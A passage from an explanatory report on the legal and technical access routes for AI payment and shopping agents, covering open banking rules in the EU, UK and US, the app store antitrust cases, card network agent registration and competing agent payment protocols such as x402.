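2. An approved certificate provider checks the licence and issues a digital certificate. It names the regulator and lists the company's authorisation number and the services it may provide.
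3. The company's software presents the certificate when it connects to the user's bank.
4. The bank checks the certificate, and the user generally has to pass strong customer authentication.
5. The software submits the payment. The bank must treat it like a payment the user made directly, unless it has an objective reason not to.

A licence from one EU country is valid in the others once the company has notified its regulator. A bank can refuse the company access only for documented reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent use, and it must report the refusal to its own regulator. If a payment turns out to be unauthorised, the bank refunds the user first and can then recover the money from the company if it was at fault. The insurance requirement helps ensure that the company can pay.

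A right of access didn't guarantee that the connections would work well. The rules on interfaces and certificates took effect in September 2019, but in June 2020 the European Banking Authority was still listing ways banks obstructed access. Some banks made users type in their account number or take extra steps to confirm their consent. In February 2021, the authority told national regulators to act against banks that hadn't removed these obstacles. Users also had to authenticate again every 90 days to keep a budgeting app connected, an interval later extended to 180 days.

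The European Commission estimated in a 2023 review that the interfaces had cost banks about €2.2 billion to build, plus around €280 million a year. It also estimated that fewer than 20 million people in the EU used these services in 2021, so the early return was modest. In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a replacement law that prohibits specific obstacles and gives users a dashboard for cancelling permissions.

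### The UK made nine banks pay for a common standard

PSD2 set out what banks had to allow but didn't prescribe a single technical design, so a company might have to connect to different banks in different ways. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had found that large banks didn't have to compete hard for customers, only about 3% of whom changed their personal current account each year. In a separate 2017 order, it required nine of the largest banks in Great Britain and Northern Ireland to adopt common standards for sharing data and starting payments. The banks also had to fund a new body to write those standards, under a CMA-approved trustee who could settle disagreements among them.

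Only four of the nine banks were ready when the system opened in January 2018, and the CMA didn't confirm that all nine had finished the work until September 2024. Performance has since improved, and the banks' interfaces have been available more than 99% of the time in most recent months, though even 99.5% availability means over three and a half hours of downtime a month. The system had 13.3 million active users in March 2025 and carried 224 million payments in 2024, up from 130 million in 2023.

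The nine banks had to pay for both the standards body and their own interfaces. The body was badly run at first. An independent investigation in 2021 found serious governance failures and a poor working environment, and the trustee resigned. The CMA had given one person a great deal of power and supervised the arrangement too lightly.

The UK system also offers variable recurring payments, which are close to an agent's mandate. The user approves a maximum for each payment and for a period such as a month, and the bank enforces both limits. The CMA required the nine banks to support these payments without charge when they move money between a person's own accounts. For most other uses, such as shopping, banks can negotiate a price.

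### What became of the US rule

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US financial reform law, gives consumers a right to electronic information about their accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took until October 2024 to finalise a rule putting it into effect. The rule would have required banks with at least $850 million in assets, along with some other companies, to share up to 24 months of transactions and the details needed to start a payment, free of charge.

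Unlike PSD2, the rule didn't create a licence. An outside company would qualify by giving the consumer a disclosure, getting signed consent and agreeing to limits on how it used the data. Banks could refuse access on security grounds in narrow circumstances, and private standards bodies would help define what was reasonable. Banks would therefore still have judged whether a company was safe, but under rules a public agency could enforce.

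A Kentucky bank and two banking associations sued on the day the CFPB finalised the rule. Under new leadership, the CFPB told the court in May 2025 that the rule was unlawful. On 29 July it changed course again and promised a new rule instead. Patomak's *CFPB Initiates New Rulemaking for Section 1033* notes that some fintech companies and aggregators had asked the president to "protect open banking" after news of JPMorgan's fees.

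In October 2025 a federal judge barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until the agency finishes reconsidering it. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) found that the CFPB had probably exceeded its authority by making banks share data with commercial third parties, and had probably failed to consider how several parts of the rule, including the decision not to ban scraping, together affected security.

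The appeals have been on hold since 30 March 2026. On 6 August the CFPB sent a new proposal to the White House office that reviews regulations, where it remained in October, according to Bloom Credit's *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) reported that the proposal's contents weren't public. In June, the same blog had said that the CFPB intended to let banks charge for requests beyond a free limit. An agent that checks an account all day would reach that limit much sooner than a budgeting app that checks it once a day.

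FDATA, a trade group for fintech companies, opposes fees and argues that no open banking system anywhere lets banks charge for data access that a consumer has authorised. The EU's rules are consistent with that claim, since banks there can't require licensed companies to pay for access.

States may act before the CFPB does. Two bills in New York would ban fees, extend access to small businesses' accounts and impose penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Consumer Finance Monitor says state officials might also try to enforce the existing federal rule, because the injunction binds only the CFPB. Banks could respond that the judge wrote that the rule's effective date should be postponed, but the order itself only forbids the CFPB to enforce the rule.

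### Does an AI agent count as the consumer's representative?

The Dodd-Frank Act defines "consumer" as an individual or an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for one. This probably doesn't cover AI agents themselves, because a legal agent is a person or company with a duty of loyalty to whoever it acts for. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, and the 2024 rule doesn't make an AI agent a representative. The more practical question is whether the company behind the AI agent qualifies.

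That company could have qualified under the 2024 rule by completing the authorisation steps. The Kentucky court read the law more narrowly, reasoning that a "representative" should resemble the agents and trustees listed beside it, who owe duties of loyalty. An AI developer that sells a service on ordinary commercial terms would probably not qualify.

Financial Health Network (2025), a non-profit that filed a joint brief in the case, argued that "consumer" had always covered anyone an individual authorised. The narrow reading also has a weakness, since it isn't clear what the word "representative" adds if a representative must have the same duties as an agent. The CFPB asks about this in *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025). The court's view is preliminary, and the new rule may settle the question differently.

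Even under the narrow reading, companies that accept a duty of loyalty could still get access to account data. JD Supra's *Glimmers Of Clarity Appear Amid Open Banking Disarray* points out that some representatives would keep a right to data. But a developer that takes money from shops to recommend their products would find a duty of loyalty hard to honour.

Access may also depend on where the agent runs. Financial Data Exchange's *Exploration Brief Agentic AI Open Finance* (2026) distinguishes an agent inside an already registered banking app from a general assistant that a user directs to a bank's website. The app's existing agreements cover the first, while the second is "operating outside any existing framework". A budgeting company can therefore add an agent without negotiating access from scratch, but the developer of a general assistant may have to negotiate with banks or rely on scraping.

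### The EU licence and Visa's registration

A payment licence and a card network's agent registration both let a company prove that somebody has approved it. The company has much firmer rights under the licence:

| | EU payment licence | Visa agent registration | US bank data agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Set by law: capital, insurance, managers and security | Set by Visa: company details, certification and security | Negotiated with each bank or through an aggregator |
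| Duty to admit | Regulator must license a company that meets the criteria, and banks must accept the licence | None in Visa's developer guide | None that the CFPB can enforce at present |
| Fees | Regulators may charge applicants, but banks can't make access depend on payment | No price in the developer guide | Negotiated; JPMorgan's prices are confidential |
| Appeal | Reasons for a refusal, and a right to go to court | No procedure in the developer guide | Whatever the contract provides |

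The right to go to court matters most to a company that competes with whoever controls access. If an EU regulator refuses the company behind the gas-bill agent, the regulator has to give its reasons, and a judge can check whether they are lawful. A developer that Visa refuses may get neither an explanation nor a review.

The licence, like Visa's registration, is mainly a check on the company, and neither is designed to measure how often an AI model pays the wrong bill. Licensing can also be slow and expensive for a start-up, whereas Visa can change its requirements as soon as it discovers a new kind of fraud.

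The case for forcing banks to admit outside companies is also stronger than the case for forcing card networks to admit agents. A user's transaction history exists mainly at their own bank, which may offer a competing budgeting app. A user making a purchase can often try another card or pay without the agent. Visa also earns money when agents use its cards, so it has a reason to admit most agents.

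Making a bank payment also involves fewer decisions than shopping. The gas-bill agent needs the right account, amount and date, and the bank can check that the user approved them. An agent buying a kettle also has to choose the shop and the product. A licence could require a shopping agent's developer to carry insurance against bad choices, but regulators would need new tests to measure how often the agent makes them.

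PSD2 requires banks and other companies that hold payment accounts, but not shops, to give licensed companies access. Under PSD2, a licensed company can make a user's bank accept its connection, but it can't make Amazon give it access to a page.

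## App store rules and the laws that changed them

Since 2008, Apple and Google have decided which outside developers' apps to allow in their app stores and what those developers pay. Courts and legislators have forced both companies to loosen their rules, and that history offers some evidence of what might happen if agent registration became as hard to avoid as the app stores.

### What the two stores controlled

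Suppose a developer sells a shopping agent as an iPhone app for $20 a month. Apple reviews the app, and every later update, before anyone can download it. If users can subscribe inside the app, Apple has generally required them to pay through its own system, In-App Purchase. Apple's standard commission is 30%, or $6 of the first payment, though the rate is 15% for small developers and many renewals. Apple's "anti-steering" rules also banned links and buttons that directed users to another way to pay, such as a cheaper subscription on the developer's website. If the developer broke the rules, Apple could remove the app, and iPhone owners had no other store to get it from.

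Google's Play Store had similar rules, but Android phones have long allowed other stores and downloads from websites. Google discouraged these with warning screens, and it made deals with phone makers and game developers that favoured Play.

In August 2020, Epic Games added its own cheaper payment option to its game *Fortnite*. Apple and Google removed the game from their app stores within hours, and Epic sued both companies the same day.

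The commission applies only to digital goods and services, so Apple takes a share of the agent's subscription but nothing from the sale when the agent buys its user a kettle.

### How well did review protect users?

Apple and Google said their controls kept out malware and fraud. Apple also argued that a single payment system made refunds and cancellations easier. It reported that in 2024 it rejected more than 1.9 million app submissions and blocked over $2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions. Google said in 2025 that it had found over 50 times more malware in apps from internet sources than in apps on Google Play.

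Both companies have a stake in these figures. Apple's rejections include apps that merely crashed or broke its business rules, and people who download apps from unfamiliar websites may take more risks in general. Still, the gap in Google's figures is so large that screening probably explains some of it.

Apple's app review also missed serious problems. In 2015, a tampered copy of Apple's programming tools infected apps that about 128 million App Store users downloaded. In 2021, the *Washington Post* judged 18 of the store's 1,000 highest-earning apps to be scams, with estimated revenue of $48 million.

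App review sometimes shut out Apple's competitors. After Apple released its own Screen Time feature in 2018, it removed or restricted at least 11 of the 17 most downloaded apps for limiting phone use, according to a *New York Times* analysis. Apple said these apps used a business tool that could expose children's data. The risk was real, but Apple had tolerated it for years, and in 2019 it let such apps use the tool again under certain conditions.

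A company can also check for malware without running the only store. Apple scans Mac apps that developers distribute from their own websites and takes no commission on their sales. These scans are less thorough than App Store review and wouldn't catch an app that overcharges people, but they show that the security check doesn't depend on the commission.

### Apple lets developers link out, for 27%

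Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled mostly for Apple in September 2021, after a trial without a jury. She rejected Epic's antitrust claims and let Apple keep requiring its own payment system inside apps. But she found the anti-steering rules unfair under California law and ordered Apple to let developers include buttons and links to other ways of paying. Apple's appeals delayed the order until January 2024.

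Apple considered two plans in response, according to an appeals court opinion reprinted in Apple's *Appendix to Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Mandate* (2026). Under the first, it would charge nothing on purchases through links but restrict how the links looked and where they appeared. Under the second, it would drop most of the restrictions but charge a 27% commission. Apple chose to impose both the commission and the restrictions.

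The 27% commission was Apple's usual 30% less 3% for processing payments. Apple knew that developers would pay more than 3% to process payments themselves, so a developer that used a link would end up worse off.

The restrictions also made links harder to use. A link couldn't look like a button or appear on the page where the app sold its subscription. Users who tapped it saw a warning that they were going to an "external website", a phrase Apple chose because it "sounds scary". They then had to log in again. Apple had calculated how many customers would have to give up partway through before linking became less profitable for developers than paying the full commission.

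In April 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in civil contempt for disobeying her order. She wrote that an Apple finance executive had "outright lied under oath". She referred the matter to federal prosecutors and banned Apple from charging any commission on purchases made outside an app. She also found that Apple's privacy and security reasons were pretexts. Apple required no warning when an app selling physical goods sent users to an outside payment service. The shopping agent could therefore send a user to pay for a kettle without a warning, but had to show one before sending the user to pay for its own subscription.

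### What Apple may charge now

The appeals court upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 but ruled that a permanent ban on commissions went too far, because the original order prohibited only fees high enough to stop developers from using links. It sent the case back to Judge Gonzalez Rogers to decide what fee would be reasonable. The court said the fee should reflect costs genuinely necessary for coordinating the links, with some allowance for intellectual property used directly in the purchases, according to eWeek's *Apple Wants Up to 15% of External App Purchases*.

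In August 2026 Apple proposed fees for outside links of 15% for standard apps, 10% for subscription renewals and some special programmes, and 5% for small developers. MacRumors' *Apple Wants to Charge Developers Up to 15 Percent for Linking Outside* (2026) reports that a fee based only on the direct costs of links would be zero, and that Apple says such a fee would ignore the value it provides to developers. Epic said the proposed rates were "far outside" what the appeals court had suggested, according to 9to5Mac (2026).

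The table shows the amounts at stake for the agent's first $20 payment. It assumes that the developer pays a typical US card-processing price of 2.9% plus 30 cents for purchases outside the app.

| Way of paying | Apple's share | Processing cost | Developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the app, at 30% | $6.00 | Included | $14.00 |
| Through a link, at 27% (2024) | $5.40 | $0.88 | $13.72 |
| Through a link, since April 2025 | Nothing | $0.88 | $19.12 |
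| Through a link, at the proposed 15% | $3.00 | $0.88 | $16.12 |

The US Supreme Court has agreed to review the contempt finding and will hear the case on 11 January 2027. According to the Court's *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026), the question is whether a court can hold a company in contempt for violating an order's "spirit" when the order doesn't mention the company's conduct. The 2021 order didn't mention commissions, so Apple argues that it can't be in contempt for charging one. The appeals court reasoned that if only an order's literal words counted, a company could obey them while defeating the order's purpose.

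AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's arguments* (2026) reports that the U.S. solicitor general took no side but agreed with Apple that violating an order's spirit isn't enough for contempt. *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Spotify, Microsoft and a coalition of 32 states and Washington, D.C. support the contempt ruling. A win for Apple could also end the ban on link fees.

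In its *Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Lower-Court Proceedings* (2026), Apple says developers are enjoying a "windfall" while it collects nothing on these purchases. Providing developers with tools and customers through the App Store does cost Apple money. But Judge Gonzalez Rogers found in 2021 that Apple had never tied its commission to the value of its intellectual property, so it's hard to say what a fair fee would be.

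### Google loses, settles and then has to comply anyway

Epic did better against Google, which a jury found in December 2023 to have an illegal monopoly. In October 2024 Judge James Donato ordered Google to carry rival app stores within Play for three years, give those stores access to Play's catalogue of apps, and let apps use other payment systems over the same period. The appeals court upheld these requirements, subject to reasonable security measures, according to JURIST's *US Ninth Circuit affirms antitrust verdict against Google*. In October 2025 the Supreme Court refused to protect Google from the order, Fortune (2025) reports.

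Google stopped requiring its own payment system for US apps on 29 October 2025. A week later, Google and Epic announced a settlement that would have changed Judge Donato's order, and they signed a new version in March 2026. In July they withdrew their request to change the order after a court-appointed economist raised concerns, according to Wilts (2026) in *Google, Epic Games abandon effort to modify US Play Store injunction*.

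Much of Epic Games and Google's private agreement survived, because most of its terms didn't depend on the judge's approval, according to the term sheet Epic published. The agreement includes lower fees for developers. Android Authority's *Android’s biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week* (2026) reports that Google is also continuing with a separate programme for registering rival app stores outside the United States. Judge Donato could ask an independent economist to examine the proposed changes to his order, but the many developers outside the United States had no such protection.

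Since 22 July 2026, Google has had to carry rival stores in the US Play Store and share its app catalogue with them, except for apps whose developers opt out. A rival store pays $5,000 a year for access, and Google still collects its service fee on apps downloaded from its catalogue through that store, according to MacRumors' *Google and Epic Abandon Injunction Modification Request* (2026). In August, Judge Donato ordered Google to make these stores easier to find. Law360's *'Anticompetitive Friction'* reports that he thought the steps users had to follow discouraged competition.

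From 1 October, Google also required US developers who use outside payment links or other billing systems to report their transactions and pay a service fee. A similar purchase through an iPhone app currently carries no commission, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. For now, developers pay less when they link out from iPhones, even though Epic won its antitrust case against Google and lost most of its case against Apple.

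### The EU writes duties in advance

The EU's Digital Markets Act sets rules for large technology companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers. Since March 2024, Apple and Google have had to let users install other app stores and let developers use other payment systems. They must also let developers promote outside offers free of charge and give developers fair terms of access, and they may not rank their own products above competitors'. They can still take necessary and proportionate security measures. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to 20% for repeated breaches.

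Apple opened the iPhone to other app stores in the EU, but under new terms that included a Core Technology Fee. Many developers would pay €0.50 a year for each installation above one million, even if their app was free. An app with three million installations could owe €1 million a year.

In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for still restricting how developers could direct customers to offers outside the App Store. The fine equalled about two days of Apple's profit in its 2024 financial year. The Commission gave Apple 60 days to comply and could have imposed daily penalties after that.

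In June 2025 Apple said EU developers could use several links, design them as they liked and promote offers on websites, in other apps or in other stores. It also introduced new fees on digital sales of up to 20% in total: 2% for bringing in a new customer, 5% or 13% for store services and 5% for Apple's technology. Developers who chose the 5% tier for store services lost features such as automatic updates, even though updates often fix security flaws and Apple cites security to justify its control. Apple appealed against the fine.

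### How long the changes took

Epic's lawsuits and the DMA all took more than four years to give developers much of practical use:

| Case | Start | First binding duty | Practical result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic v. Apple | Lawsuit, August 2020 | January 2024 | US links without a commission, April 2025 | 4 years 8 months |
| Epic v. Google | Lawsuit, August 2020 | October 2025 | Rival stores inside Play, July 2026 | 5 years 11 months |
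| Digital Markets Act, for Apple's links | Proposal, December 2020 | March 2024 | Looser rules on links, with new fees, June 2025 | 4 years 6 months |

Epic could wait because *Fortnite* also earned money on game consoles and computers. A start-up that sells a $20 shopping agent would probably go out of business while waiting. Apple kept collecting its usual commission for most of this time, so it benefited from delay even if it expected to lose.

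The companies also protected their income by charging fees on what regulators or courts had made them allow. In 2022 Apple let Dutch dating apps use other payment systems but charged them 27%. In South Korea, where a 2021 law had banned compulsory payment systems, it charged 26%. The 27% commission in the US followed the same pattern. If an order requires a company to open its system but doesn't address its fees, developers can be left with a right that isn't worth using.

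### What the stores require of AI apps

Both stores now have rules that affect AI agents. In November 2025 Apple amended its review guidelines so that an app must clearly disclose when it shares personal data with "third-party AI" and get the user's explicit permission first. The shopping agent needs this permission to send a user's address and past orders to another company's model. A developer that runs its own model on its own servers may not need it, although Apple's other privacy rules still apply.

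Apple's guidelines make developers responsible for chatbots, plug-ins and small programs that run inside their apps. They also generally forbid apps from downloading code that changes what the apps do. This restriction protects the review process, since an app could otherwise pass review and then change its function, but it could also hamper agents that write new software for each task. Google Play requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive results.

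For agents that operate other apps, Google's rules on Android's accessibility service matter more. The service lets software read the screen and press buttons, mainly to help disabled people. A policy that Google updated in late 2025 bars apps on Play from using it to plan and carry out actions autonomously. The service could expose a user's bank details and messages, so a strict rule is reasonable. But in early 2026 Google announced that its own assistant, Gemini, would carry out tasks inside other companies' Android apps, such as ordering a taxi. By then, the European Commission had opened proceedings under the DMA to specify how Google must give competing AI services access to Android features that Gemini uses.

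### How agent registration compares

Visa's registration is less demanding than app review and easier to avoid:

| | Apple's App Store in the United States | Visa's agent registration |
|---|---|---|
| Control of entry | Apple reviews each app and update | Visa approves the company, its connection and its agent's identity |
| Fees | Usually 15% or 30% on digital sales inside apps | No price in the developer guide |
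| Self-preference | Apple sells apps and services that compete with those it reviews | Visa earns money from card payments, which agents could steer users away from |
| Security benefit | Catches some malware and fraud | Makes impersonation harder and names a responsible company |
| Ability to leave | The user buys another kind of phone, or the developer offers a website | The user picks another payment method, or the agent types in a card number |

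App stores differ from payment networks most in how hard they are to leave. An iPhone owner who wants an app that Apple has rejected may have to replace a phone costing several hundred dollars, while an agent's user can usually pay with another card.

Visa's incentives are closest to Apple's when an agent points its user to a cheaper way to pay, as *Fortnite* did. Visa's developer guide doesn't forbid this, but a network that controlled registration could add such a condition later. In 2018 the US Supreme Court allowed American Express to stop merchants from steering customers to cheaper cards. Judge Gonzalez Rogers distinguished Apple's rule from American Express's because Apple had kept users from learning that other options existed. A network that forbade agents to mention cheaper ways to pay would keep users uninformed in much the same way.

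## Competing protocols, shared standards and other ways to pay

A developer that objects to a card network's conditions could look for another protocol or another way to pay. At least six protocols cover purchases by AI agents, but some serve different purposes, and the same few companies help run most of them.

### Which protocols compete

| Protocol | What it does | Closest rival | What it can work with |
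|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Identifies the agent to a shop | Other lists of agents that use Web Bot Auth, such as Cloudflare's | Any checkout protocol |
| AP2 | Proves what the user authorised | The payment limits in the Agentic Commerce Protocol | UCP and x402 |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Lets an agent choose goods and check out | Agentic Commerce Protocol | AP2 |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | Handles the basket, the checkout and a payment token | UCP | Card processors such as Stripe |
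| Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) | Lets a program pay for a single web request | x402 | Several payment methods |
| x402 | Lets a program pay for a single web request | MPP | AP2 |

In a single purchase, an agent buying a kettle could identify itself with the Trusted Agent Protocol, fill its basket through UCP, prove its user's permission with an AP2 mandate, and then pay with a Visa token. UCP and ACP, however, compete, because a shop that supports only one can't take an order from an agent that uses only the other.

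x402 and MPP compete for much smaller payments, such as a cent for one piece of data. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, explain that x402 ties access to a web resource directly to the payment check, while MPP keeps the request for payment separate from the method of paying. Bloomberg's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) described x402 as one of at least two competing standards. The rivalry is an odd one, though. Stripe developed MPP with Tempo, a blockchain company it helped start, and it also joined Coinbase and Cloudflare in forming the x402 Foundation.

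### Who decides what the protocols require

| Protocol | Who runs it | Terms | Who decides on changes | Adoption so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Public specification | Visa | Visa requires it of agents that register |
| AP2 | FIDO Alliance, after Google donated it | Apache 2.0 licence | FIDO's payments working group | Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment |
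| UCP | Google and Shopify, with other companies | Apache 2.0 licence | A technical council, by majority vote | Ten companies sit on the council |
| ACP | OpenAI and Stripe | Apache 2.0 licence | The two companies, by consensus | Purchases in ChatGPT |
| MPP | Stripe and Tempo | Public specification | Stripe and Tempo | Stripe's merchants can accept it |
| x402 | x402 Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation | Apache 2.0 licence | A technical project separate from the foundation's board | Over 100 million payments, most of them tiny |

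The Apache licence lets anyone use, copy and change a protocol without paying. A developer that dislikes a new version can therefore publish its own, but this achieves little unless shops support it.

Some companies have more votes on UCP than others. Under UCP's published governance rules, Google and Shopify each held four seats on a council of 12. In April 2026, Universal Commerce Protocol (2026) announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe had joined Google, Shopify, Etsy, Target and Wayfair on the council. *UCP Tech Council Expands*, a developer's blog post, puts the new total at 16 members. If Google and Shopify kept their eight seats, together they have half the votes, which is enough to block any change but one vote short of passing it.

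ACP lists OpenAI and Stripe as joint governors, with a commitment to involve a broader community later. The guide *ACP*, from the payment vendor xpay, also lists Meta as a founding maintainer.

The x402 Foundation is more formal. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, launched it in July with 40 members. According to the Linux Foundation's *The x402 Foundation Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, a premier member pays $200,000 a year and appoints one member of the board. General members pay between $25,000 and $75,000 and share one seat, which the board fills. The foundation launched with 17 premier members, including Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Stripe, and 18 general members. If every premier member filled its seat, the general members together had one of 18 votes.

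The board controls the foundation's money and can set up programmes to certify products that follow the standard. But its charter gives it no authority over the protocol's technical direction, and Linux Foundation's *The x402 Foundation* says technical work is open to all contributors. A start-up can propose a change to x402 without paying for membership, although it would have little influence over any certification programme.

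The FIDO Alliance's work could matter most for card payments. On 28 April 2026 the alliance, which also develops the standards behind passkeys, announced it would write shared standards for agents, drawing on Google's AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Andrew Shikiar, its chief executive, wrote that members from Visa and Mastercard chair the payments group. Chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI lead another group on how agents prove their identity and authority.

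FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* calls the two contributions a foundation that the group will evaluate and develop, so the final standard may differ from today's AP2. Google no longer controls AP2 alone, but *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (Nawrocki, 2026) points out that the donation also helps keep Google embedded in the field. The donation also means that people from the two largest Western card networks lead work on a standard that agents might use to pay without a card.

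Companies have formed other groups, including the Agentic Trust and Commerce Forum and an alliance convened by Rain, which issues payment cards that draw on stablecoins. Neither group runs any of the six protocols.

### The networks offer to connect the protocols

A shop that wants orders from every agent would have to build a connection for each protocol and update it whenever the protocol changes. Visa's Intelligent Commerce Connect and Mastercard's Agent Connect are meant to save shops this work by linking them to agents that use different protocols. For example, an agent built for UCP could buy a kettle from a shop that supports only ACP.

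Small shops have the most to gain, since few could afford several separate connections. But the network's service then sits between the agent and the shop, even if both use open protocols. The network decides which protocols to support and could require registration or its own tokens as a condition of use. An open licence doesn't prevent this because it covers only the protocol, not the service built on it.

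Shops do have alternatives. Stripe, for example, sells its own service for taking orders from several agents through one connection.

### How a card-security standard became law

If one of these standards becomes widely used, legislators might adopt it. Some US states have already done this with a private standard for card security.

In 2004 the major card networks agreed on the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, usually called PCI DSS, which tells merchants and processors how to protect card data. American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa set up a council in 2006 to maintain it. The networks enforce it through acquirers' contracts with merchants, and three states have also written it into law in different ways:

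- **Minnesota** copied one part of the standard in 2007. Its law bans merchants from keeping sensitive data, such as a card's security code, after a payment goes through. A merchant that breaks the rule and suffers a data breach must repay banks' costs.
- **Nevada** has since 2010 required merchants that accept cards to follow the current version of PCI DSS.
- **Washington** passed a law in 2010 that can make large merchants and processors pay for replacement cards after a careless breach. It exempts companies that had passed a PCI assessment within the previous year.

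Nevada gave the council the most power, because a new version of the standard changes merchants' legal duties without another vote in the legislature. When the last requirements of version 4 took effect in March 2025, Nevada's merchants had to meet them by law. Minnesota's rule stays the same until legislators change it.

A state could protect a shop from some claims over an agent's purchase if the shop had checked the agent's signature under a named standard, much as Washington State did for data breaches. The check would remain voluntary, but shops would have a strong reason to adopt it. But most states never wrote PCI DSS into law, and merchants there follow it because their contracts require it. A standard for agents could also spread through contracts.

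### An x402 payment, step by step

x402 is the best-documented way for an agent to pay without a card. Suppose an agent comparing kettles wants a test report that costs one cent. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, describe how such a payment works:

1. The agent asks the seller's server for the report.
2. The server replies with the web's status code 402, which means "Payment Required", and its terms. It wants one cent in USDC, a dollar stablecoin that the company Circle issues. It also gives the address to pay and the blockchain to use, such as Coinbase's Base.
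3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation that states the amount, the payee and when it expires. The agent sends its request again with the authorisation attached.
4. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a company that handles x402 payments for sellers. The facilitator checks that it is valid and matches the seller's terms.
5. The server prepares the report and asks the facilitator to settle the payment. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
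6. The cent moves from the agent's wallet to the seller's, and the server sends the report.

The agent doesn't need a card network's approval, only a wallet with some USDC in it. The seller doesn't need an acquirer.

But the buyer loses the protections that come with a card. Wang and colleagues note that a settled x402 payment is effectively irreversible and that there are no chargebacks. If the report is on the wrong subject, the agent's user has to ask the seller for a refund.

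Escrow could help with larger purchases. Coinbase and Shopify's Commerce Payments Protocol can hold the buyer's money in a blockchain contract until an operator releases it to the seller. If the operator does nothing before a deadline, the buyer can take the money back. In *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026) propose a way to coordinate such holds with a seller's orders and bookings, so that a hotel doesn't release a room while it still holds the guest's money. They work for XDC AI, which would operate the system, and haven't yet measured it in use. The buyer would still have to trust the operator to release the money only after delivery.

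### How much money x402 moves

The case for x402 is strongest for tiny payments. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that card systems are poorly suited to frequent small payments because each one needs its own authorisation. At a typical US price of 2.9% plus 30 cents, the card fee on a one-cent payment would be about 30 times the payment itself. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of settling a basic x402 payment on Base at $0.00072 in November 2026, or about 7% of a cent.

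Wang and colleagues counted about 120 million x402 transactions on the blockchains Base and Solana between May and December 2025. They also cite figures from x402scan, a site that tracks x402, of more than 150 million transactions worth over $40 million, an average of about 27 cents each. By comparison, Stripe recorded $20 million in agents' orders in four days of November 2026.

Some x402 activity is artificial. In an updated version of *Web3 × AI Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined every payment through one x402 contract on Base up to September 2026. They found 432,913 payments worth $130,171, but nearly $104,000 of that moved on 4 December 2025 alone. That day, wallets split $9,997 in half, then in half again, and many passed on almost everything they received. At least 42% of the day's total was the same money counted more than once.

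Without that day, the contract handled about $26,500 in roughly ten months. The number of monthly payments fell from 240,098 in March 2026 to 1,098 in August. These figures don't measure x402 as a whole, because most payments on Base bypass this contract. But they show why the number of transactions is a poor guide to real demand, since anyone with two wallets can pay themselves thousands of times for a few dollars in fees.

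A broader and more recent study by You and colleagues sampled 26,653 USDC payments of the kind x402 uses on Base between May and November 2026. The median payment was $0.0055, just over half a cent, and 99% of those they could decode were below a dollar. Scaling up their 60 short samples suggests very roughly 57 million payments over the period, or 290,000 a day. Wang and colleagues had found a peak of about 3.5 million a day in late 2025, although their count included Solana.

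x402 also relies heavily on one company. In the 2026 sample, Coinbase submitted 92.5% of the payments that You and colleagues could trace to a known facilitator. Wang and colleagues found that 93% of sellers' servers used only one facilitator. A seller can switch to another or run its own, so Coinbase's position is easier to challenge than Visa's. But if Coinbase stopped serving a seller tomorrow, most agents would be unable to pay that seller until it switched.

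### What the security studies found

Wang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators that together handled 99% of x402 transactions. All 15 broke at least one of eight basic security rules. The researchers confirmed that a buyer could get something without paying in two cases, and judged ten other facilitators to be at high risk of this. One large facilitator had a flaw that could have let an attacker take its money. The researchers reported the problems privately, and several companies, including Coinbase, made changes.

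Much of the risk to sellers comes from the gap between steps 4 and 5. If a seller hands over the report as soon as the facilitator has checked the authorisation, the payment can still fail on the blockchain. About 2% of attempted settlements on Base failed in late 2025. An x402 seller has no guarantee like the issuer's approval that a shop relies on when it takes a card. Sellers can avoid the problem by waiting for settlement before they deliver.

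A study by You and colleagues found that the stablecoin's software enforces the amount and payee that the wallet signed, but usually not which order the payment is for. In 98.7% of the payments they sampled, anyone who obtained the signed authorisation could have submitted it. That person couldn't redirect the money or increase the amount, but could delay the payment or, if the seller kept poor records, pass it off as payment for another order at the same price. An AP2 mandate may name the exact order, but this protects the buyer only if some other software checks it.

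Protocols built for card payments have similar problems. Jiang and colleagues built mathematical models of x402, MPP, AP2 and ACP, and tested whether the user's authorisation, the payment and the delivery stayed consistent. They found 40 previously undocumented ways for the three to become inconsistent even when each step was valid on its own. They confirmed ten with working code or similar tests, so the other 30 may be harder to exploit in practice.

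### Could an agent pay by bank transfer instead?

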